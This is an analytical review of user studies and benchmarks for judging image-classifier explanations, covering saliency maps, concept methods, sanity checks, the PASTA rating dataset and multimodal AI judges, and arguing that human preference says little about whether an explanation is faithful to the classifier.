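Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested directly whether people could find out which attributes a classifier uses. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also linked colour and block shape to the categories. They changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network relied on leg position, colour and block shape, and that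 background and body posture had no consistent effect.

The researchers recruited 240 people and kept the answers of 192. Participants had to say whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would have been right half the time. Each person saw one of three displays:

- The first was a grid of 50 plain images, sorted into five columns by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy.
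- The second showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to change the network's answer.
- The third presented automatically discovered concepts, each as a row of images with the relevant regions highlighted.

| Attribute | Plain images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
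| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants did about as well with plain images as with counterfactuals, and clearly better than with concept explanations. With concept explanations, they did worse than guessing on every attribute. They often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlights usually covered the whole animal. Colour, shape and posture occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels can't show which of the three matters.

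This is a hard test for concept explanations. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that they would fail for this reason, and the concepts they displayed were only weakly correlated with the network's output. Clearly named concepts might have done better. The result still shows that an explanation can leave people worse informed than a sorted set of the classifier's outputs, which takes almost no work to produce.

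The imaginary animals also show how people can predict a classifier without understanding it well. The network was right on 96.7% of test images, and the position of the legs nearly always determined the right answer. Someone who looked only at the legs could predict most of the network's answers without noticing that it also used colour. Missing this would barely lower their score on a prediction test, because changing the colour altered the network's answer in only 7% of cases. But an auditor looking for hidden biases would consider the omission serious.

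A good prediction score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the classifier. The score is most informative when the test includes cases where different ideas about the classifier lead to different predictions. In this experiment, for example, researchers could show animals with ambiguous legs and varying colours.

### Judging whether the answer is right

Users often need to decide whether to accept a classifier's answer, which is different from predicting it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. Some also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training images from the predicted category. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition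 of the category and three typical examples, so any benefit of the similar images went beyond showing what the category looks like.

| What participants saw in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another saliency method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
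| Three most similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did on ImageNet, but on dog breeds people did significantly worse with them than with no explanation. Lay people can't easily tell nearly identical breeds apart, so seeing three similar dogs could make a wrong answer look convincing.

These figures depend on the mix of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, partly because the researchers had altered some photographs to fool it. Always answering "wrong" would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dog breeds. When the researchers counted only unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, similar images scored highest for dogs too, at 82.9%. People who saw explanations tended to accept more of the classifier's answers, which raises accuracy when most of them are right.

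The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. The researchers call this difference significant, but it is very uncertain with so few people. A standard comparison of the group averages gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 19 percentage points. Lay participants also did better with similar images, but the expert results add little further evidence.

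*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw an explanation of a bird classifier's answer and said whether they thought the answer was right. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to see an explanation as support for the answer it comes with. However, there was no group without explanations, so participants may have trusted the classifier regardless of the explanations.

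In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers, without category names, and picked the answer the classifier had given. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants chose correctly 69% of the time when the classifier was right and 54% when it was wrong. With BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, the figures were 50% and 30%. BagNet always chooses the category with the most evidence on its map, so participants only had to find the reddest of the four maps. The maps looked too similar for people to do this reliably, even though they show exactly how BagNet reaches its answer.

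Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they understood the method. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, but fell to 3.5 after participants learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and none said they had done better. This matters for the second step because people choosing between explanations can only go by how well they think they understand, and without feedback they may overrate an explanation from which they learned little.

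### When people like what works

In some studies, the explanations people prefer are also the ones they perform better with. The clearest example is similar training images, which were preferred by a wide margin in the image survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues and gave the best results on ImageNet in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Such images mainly help people check whether an answer is sensible, so this is stronger evidence that preference is linked to judging answers well than to predicting the classifier.

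Accuracy and ratings also rose together in the study by Bilgiç and colleagues, but participants rated each map after seeing the correct answer, so their ratings could reflect whether they had answered correctly.

*Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021; later retitled *When Stability meets Sufficiency*) compared preference and performance among the same people. Its method, PSEM, shows a series of ever smaller parts of an image, each sufficient for the classifier to keep its answer. The survey compared PSEM with LIME and with CEM-PP, which shows only one small sufficient part.

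The 37 participants had quantitative backgrounds. For each of ten handwritten digits, they saw explanations from two classifiers, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2% accurate. They knew, for example, that one had answered "6" and the other "5", and had to say which was which or answer "cannot tell". At the end, they chose the most useful method.

| Method | Correct answers | People who found it most useful |
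|---|---|---|
| PSEM | 58.9% | 15 |
| LIME | 43.5% | 9 |
| CEM-PP | 41.1% | 13 |

PSEM did best on both measures, and the people who preferred it did particularly well with it. But the question about usefulness came last, so participants may have preferred PSEM because they had noticed it worked for them. This would support the second step for people who have already used the methods on a real task, but it is much weaker evidence about surveys in which people look at several maps for a few seconds and choose one.

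The preference was also far from unanimous, as 22 of the 37 participants chose a method with which the group as a whole had done worse. CEM-PP received more votes than LIME despite a slightly lower score, perhaps because participants were more often unable to decide with LIME. People may value an explanation that lets them reach an answer, even when the answer is wrong.

### Explanations that people ignore

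Defenders of preference surveys can reply that liking matters in itself, because an explanation can't help someone who ignores it. Luss and Dhurandhar similarly argue that an explanation users can't extract any information from is no better in practice than a bad one. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people often rely on the classifier's answers and pay little attention to the explanations.

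People also want explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Some people may therefore accept a less accurate classifier to get explanations that help them very little.

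An explanation method's practical value depends on how many people use it. Suppose one explanation raises prediction accuracy by 10 percentage points for those who study it, but only half of users do, while another raises it by 6 points and everyone studies it. The second is more useful overall because its average gain is 6 points, compared with 5 for the first. Participants in experiments are paid to study the explanations, so a prediction test alone would favour the first.

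By the same calculation, a misleading explanation does more harm the more people consult it. When Nguyen's team altered photographs of dogs to fool the classifier, people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the classifier's wrong answers more often than people who saw only its confidence. A method's popularity therefore doesn't show whether its effect is good or bad.

Researchers sometimes use first impressions to decide which methods to test. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its maps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients after a pilot because the maps seemed too noisy to be useful. But both methods significantly improved people's predictions in Colin and colleagues' leaf task. People may need a better display or more practice to use a noisy map, and a short prediction test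 would show whether the map is worth that effort.

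## Whether preferred explanations are true to the classifier

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "zebra". One relies on the stripes and the other on the grass, but an explanation method draws the same map for both, highlighting the zebra's flank in red. The map is true only of the first classifier. A person who sees only the photograph, the label and the map sees the same thing in both cases, so they will give the map the same rating each time, however carefully they look.

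All a viewer can judge is the map's plausibility and how clear it looks.

People's preference for an explanation is some evidence that it is true to the classifier. An accurate classifier trained on varied photographs probably relies on the animal more than the background, so a map that marks the animal is probably right. Suppose this holds for 90 classifiers out of 100. A program that outlined the main object without consulting the classifier would be right about those 90 but wrong about the ten that rely on something else, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow. People often want explanations precisely to find such classifiers.

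### Scrambling the network

If a map shows what a classifier has learned, it should change when the classifier forgets everything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They illustrate it with a very simple model:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient of this function is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation consists of the weights. If training produced weights of 5 and 0.1, the explanation assigns far more importance to the first input. Replacing the weights with random numbers changes the explanation, as it should.

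Researchers make a map from a trained image classifier, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and make a new map of the same photograph. They can scramble all the layers at once, scramble them one after another, or scramble only one. They then measure how similar the two maps are, for example by ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the ranks. In a related test, they train the same kind of network on photographs with shuffled labels, which should also produce a different map.

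The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports Adebayo and colleagues' observation that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Guided Backpropagation's edge-like maps can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. Participants in Kares and colleagues' study were about as satisfied with these maps as with Grad-CAM's.

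Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a failure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. Guided Backpropagation modifies them by discarding negative values, which fits the original result. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined each network's answer, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. When a picture contains only one object on an empty background, a map has little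 else to mark, whatever the network has learned.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is true to the classifier either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling the weights changed its maps a great deal and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights in some way, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

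Researchers could also use the test as a control in preference surveys by including maps from a scrambled network under the original label. If participants rated these as highly as maps from the trained network, their ratings would contain no information about what the classifier had learned. The surveys by Jeyakumar, Rashid and Prabhakaran and their colleagues included no such maps.

### Asking for what participants cannot know

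Some surveys include direct questions about faithfulness. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) introduced PCBM-ReD, which rebuilds an existing image classifier as a concept bottleneck model. It finds patterns in the network's responses, uses language models to describe them in words, and approximates the network's internal representation of each photograph as a weighted sum of these concepts.

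The researchers showed 39 volunteers ten correctly classified images each, with the predicted category and the three concepts that contributed most to the prediction. For a photograph labelled "lorikeet", one concept was brightly coloured plumage with green, blue and red feathers. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the concepts were visible features, that they described the image faithfully, and that "there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction".

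A volunteer can see the feathers and knows that bright feathers are a good way to recognise a lorikeet, but cannot know whether they caused this classifier's answer. The paper does not consistently separate the two ideas, because its main text describes the same item as asking about a causal link to "class labels". That question is about birds, and people can answer it without knowing anything about the classifier.

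PCBM-ReD scored higher than a version without its filtering step, in which a language model rates each candidate concept from 1 to 10 and the system drops those rated 6 or less. Gong and colleagues conclude that this step removes "non-causal concepts". But they instructed the language model to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds, so the step removes concepts that sound irrelevant, and volunteers then find the remaining ones more relevant.

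This could hide what an auditor is looking for. If the original network recognised wolves by the snow, the language model would probably reject "snow" as a concept. The information about snow could still survive in the weighted sum, which reproduces the network's description of the photograph as closely as it can with the remaining concepts. The explanation might then attribute the snow's effect to "thick grey fur". Three concepts are also a small part of the sum, since the paper's appendix gives 650 as the lowest number considered for describing an image.

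If the survey had asked volunteers whether they themselves would call the bird a lorikeet because of these features, their answers would probably have been similar. But nobody would have mistaken those answers for evidence about the classifier.

### What raters reward and forgive

A survey can also tell participants that the maps are true to the classifier. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The instructions said that the maps "explain what parts the AI used", and the question was how good the AI was at explaining the cat or dog. The researchers state that they assume the maps are faithful. Their study is useful instead for comparing the ratings with what other people had marked on the same photographs.

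For each photograph, ten other workers had outlined the areas most relevant to the animal. The researchers combined these outlines into a mask, giving more weight to areas that more workers selected and removing any background. Ratings correlated moderately with how well a map matched this mask (0.43), and less with how well it matched the animal's full outline (0.27). For living things, workers were especially likely to select the face, so raters seem to have given higher ratings to maps that marked the parts people look for.

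The ratings also departed from the human masks in several ways:

- **Leniency.** No participant gave any map less than 3, although several matched the masks very poorly. These were mostly photographs with more than one animal, in which the map had marked only one of them.
- **Appearance.** Participants gave LIME's blocky patches lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth blobs for the same photographs and classifier. The published trend lines suggest that, for a rating in the middle of the scale, a Grad-CAM map had an average error of about 0.64 and a LIME map about 0.58. A smooth map could therefore be further from the human mask and still earn the same rating.
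- **Background.** Participants seemed to forgive maps that marked background and to punish those that missed part of the animal.

The evidence for the last of these is weaker than the paper suggests. The evidence is a flatter trend line for maps with background errors (a slope of −0.12, compared with −0.31 for maps with missing parts). These lines predict a map's error from its rating, so the line for background errors would be flatter if those errors varied less in size, even if participants marked down both kinds of error equally.

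If people do forgive highlighted background, the effect goes beyond their ratings. Mohseni and colleagues assume that when a map highlights the background, the classifier is using it. Under that assumption, a rater who treats highlighted snow around a dog as slight untidiness misses the most important information on the map, which is that the classifier uses the snow.

### Six questions and 633,000 ratings

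The largest collection of such ratings is PASTA, which Kazmierczak and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They took 250 photographs from each of four collections, which cover indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments. They explained the answers of several classifiers with 20 methods, 14 that produce saliency maps and six that produce lists of concepts. This gave 46 pairings of a method with a classifier, and annotators saw explanations from about 21 of them for each photograph.

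Five annotators answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale. With 21,100 explanations, that makes 633,000 ratings.

| What annotators judged | Quality the question was meant to measure |
|---|---|
| Is the explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class? | Trustworthiness |
| Can the explanation be trusted overall? | Trustworthiness |
| Is it easy to understand? | Complexity |
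| Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture? | Objectivity |
| How much does it change after a slight alteration to the photograph that leaves the prediction the same? | Robustness (a small change is good) |
| How much does it change after a strong alteration that changes the prediction? | Robustness (a large change is good) |

The 24 annotators were 17 women and 7 men, all based in India and aged 19 to 37, with an average age of about 25. The researchers developed the procedure with a psychologist, trained the annotators in deep learning and explanation methods, and held weekly meetings to clear up confusion. The training should have made the ratings more consistent, but the ratings come from a small, similar group of people who had learned what explanations are supposed to do.

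According to the appendix, each annotator's task was to rate 147 explanations. That can't be the whole task, because 24 people would each have had to rate about 4,400 to produce the published total.

Kazmierczak and colleagues report that annotators rated saliency maps above concept-based explanations on every question except the last. This preference is small and depends on the averaging method. If all 46 kinds of explanation count equally, maps and concepts both score about 2.8 on consistency with the annotator's own explanation, and maps score 3.5 and concepts 3.4 on ease of understanding. On the last question, maps then score slightly higher than concepts (4.5 to 4.4), the opposite of the published result. The results presumably differ because some kinds of explanation received many more ratings than others.

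The classifier affected scores more than the explanation format did. FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from several layers, scored 3.50 for consistency on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but 2.28 on a vision transformer. Most of the concept-based explanations came from still other classifiers, so the comparison between formats is partly a comparison between classifiers.

### What annotators took "trust" to mean

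Of PASTA's questions, the one about trust came closest to measuring whether an explanation was true to the classifier. Answers to it averaged 2.82, compared with 2.83 for the question about how annotators would explain the category themselves. For individual kinds of explanation, the two averages rarely differed by more than 0.02. Annotators seem to have decided whether to trust an explanation by checking whether they agreed with it.

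The researchers later asked 15 annotators to rank the six questions by difficulty. The annotators ranked the question about trust second easiest, after the one about ease of understanding. They ranked the questions about changes after an alteration hardest, though they could answer those by comparing two pictures on the screen.

To test whether the ratings were related to faithfulness, the researchers measured faithfulness separately for the saliency maps. They altered the pixels that a map marked as unimportant, and then those it marked as important. If the map is faithful, the first change should barely affect the classifier's confidence and the second should affect it strongly. The correlation between faithfulness and consistency ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, depending on how the researchers altered the pixels and calculated the correlation. They conclude that people can't judge faithfulness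 because they can't see how the model works. Elsewhere in the appendix, however, they describe the same low ratings as a judgement of the explanations' "faithfulness to the model", which by their own argument the annotators could not make.

Averages for a single classifier suggest that the correlation across the whole collection may be misleading. These are some of the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Consistency rating | Faithfulness |
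|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 0.11 |
| Deep Feature Factorization | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 0.13 |
| AblationCAM | 2.71 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 0.15 |

Of the 13 methods applied to this network, LIME had the lowest rating and the highest faithfulness, while FullGrad had the highest rating and tied for the lowest faithfulness. Maps from ResNet50 scored higher on both measures than maps from the other classifiers. This difference between classifiers could by itself produce a slight positive correlation between rating and faithfulness in the combined data, even if people preferred the less faithful maps of each classifier.

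The differences in faithfulness are very small compared with their reported spread of about 0.2, so the table doesn't show that people prefer false maps. On the vision transformer and on CLIP, the faithfulness measure was about 0.02 for every method, so there was almost no variation for the ratings to correlate with. The data do show that nobody could have used the ratings to pick out the more faithful maps.

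### A model that predicts the ratings

The PASTA-score is a model trained to predict human ratings, which are expensive to collect. A vision-language model first encodes the explanation as a vector, using either the photograph with the map on top or a sentence listing the 15 strongest concepts. A small network then takes this vector and the predicted category and estimates the most common rating among the five annotators. No photograph or kind of explanation used in training appears in the test.

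The best version of the model reached a weighted kappa of 0.47 on the question about how annotators would explain the category themselves, while a single annotator measured against the majority rating reached 0.85. The model did about as well on the trust question, but its best results on the other four questions were between 0.18 and 0.24, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for annotators.

The comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because each one's own rating counted toward the majority. Comparing each annotator with the other four would be fairer. Even so, the model's average squared error on the first question was about 1, which is large on a five-point scale.

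The researchers also compared the PASTA-score with another group's measure of human expectations, which ranked RISE first, Grad-CAM second and Guided Backpropagation last. The PASTA-score also ranks Guided Backpropagation last (1.85), but it puts Grad-CAM (3.15) slightly ahead of RISE (3.11). The researchers call the two rankings consistent, though they agree only on last place.

Even if the PASTA-score predicted the ratings better, it would not test whether an explanation is true to the classifier. The scoring model receives a picture and a label and has no access to the classifier. If a trained network and a scrambled one produced identical maps, both maps would get the same score.

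One of the researchers' own applications shows how this can mislead. They scored maps from CLIP models of increasing size, and for methods that build their maps from the network's internal responses, scores fell as the models grew. They say the most plausible reason is that larger models store information in a few patches of the image, which show up as odd spots in the background. If so, the spots could accurately reflect something the model does. The lower scores show that people would probably dislike these maps, but the explanation method may not be at fault.

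### Optimising a map for approval

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried to make RISE's maps more appealing, by changing the weight it gives each random mask to

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{proba}}$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{proba}}$ the classifier's score for the category. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary RISE. With $\lambda = 1$, only the predicted rating counts.

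Mixing in some predicted preference made the maps slightly more precise, with fewer vague areas. When the researchers used predicted preference alone ($\lambda = 1$), the maps "hallucinate zones of interest" and left out others. They had warned that such an explainer would neglect the model's true behaviour. This follows from the formula, since the classifier's response to the masks has no influence on the map at $\lambda = 1$.

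The experiment shows how easily a method can become unfaithful to the classifier when its designers reward approval. It is weaker evidence about human taste, because the researchers illustrate the result with a few example images and don't report showing the new maps to annotators. The PASTA-score also predicts ratings imperfectly, so some of the false regions may result from its mistakes rather than from anything people like. For example, the researchers noticed that the score favours large highlighted areas.

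A team that tries ten versions of a method and keeps the one users like best is also optimising for approval, even without a formula. Measuring the faithfulness of each version would show whether the maps had become less true to the classifier.

### Can an explanation become clearer and truer?

An explanation can be both easy to understand and true to the classifier. Removing random noise from a map or giving a concept an accurate name makes an explanation easier to read without changing the information it gives about the classifier. Two results appear to support the stronger claim that these two qualities tend to improve together.

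For each photograph, the PASTA researchers selected the explanation of ResNet50's answer with the highest PASTA-score, which was a FullGrad map nearly half the time. The selected explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. The researchers conclude that the score can make explanations more interpretable "without compromising their faithfulness".

The figures are compatible with that, but the gain of 0.005 is reported without a margin of error and is far smaller than the usual variation between explanations. The selection is also compared with an average that includes the least faithful method, which is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with the most faithful method would be more useful to someone who wants explanations that are true to the classifier. It also helped that the score could choose only among maps that existing methods had already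 derived from the classifier. The result was very different in the RISE experiment, where the score could shape the map itself.

The other result comes from ConEx, the concept-based method whose concepts people matched and named most successfully. Elisha and colleagues also tested how well its concepts account for the classifier's behaviour by revealing or masking the most important concepts in a photograph and measuring how the classifier responded. ConEx did best on this test too, and they take this as support for the view that faithfulness can make explanations easier to understand.

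Their other two methods don't fit the pattern so well:

| Method | Revealing concepts (higher is better) | Masking concepts (lower is better) | Correct matches by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 58% |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 34% |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 72% |

MCD beats ACE on both tests of faithfulness, yet people matched its concepts much less accurately. The share of concepts that people said they recognised ranks the methods in the same order as faithfulness, although the difference between ACE and MCD on that measure was not significant. Three methods are too few to establish a trend. ConEx also differs from the other two in several ways at once, including how it cuts out image regions and names concepts. Cleaner regions could improve both the faithfulness and the user-study results without one causing the other.

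### Multimodal models as judges

Some researchers now replace human raters with general-purpose AI models that can process text and images. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) uses such a model to score the written explanations of an image classifier from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. To check the AI model's scores, three researchers scored a sample of the explanations using the same written criteria. Their screen showed the predicted label in green if it was right and in red if it was wrong, which could easily have influenced how good an explanation seemed.

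Close agreement in such a check would show that the model applies the criteria as the researchers do, but not that either can tell a true explanation from a false one, because both can make the same mistake when shown the same screen.

Explanations can sway the models that judge them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges with and without explanations written by other AI models. On one measure of reliability, adding explanations written by GPT-5.4 mini lowered the score of InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, from 41.7% to 10.4%, and GPT-5.4's score from 35.4% to 27.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. The results are a good reason to test any automated judge with convincing explanations that are known to be false, although these judges were not rating saliency maps.

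Human raters rarely get evidence about the classifier, but *CAuSE* (2025) gives it to its judge. The classifier uses both text and images. For each of its answers, the judge receives the input, the predicted label, and a LIME analysis of the words and image regions that influenced the prediction. It then ranks three written explanations by how well they reflect both the prediction and the LIME analysis.

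This gives the judge the information it needs for its task, which someone rating a map by eye lacks, and researchers could give human participants the same information. The ranking still depends on LIME, so if LIME misrepresents the classifier, the judge will prefer whichever explanation repeats the error.
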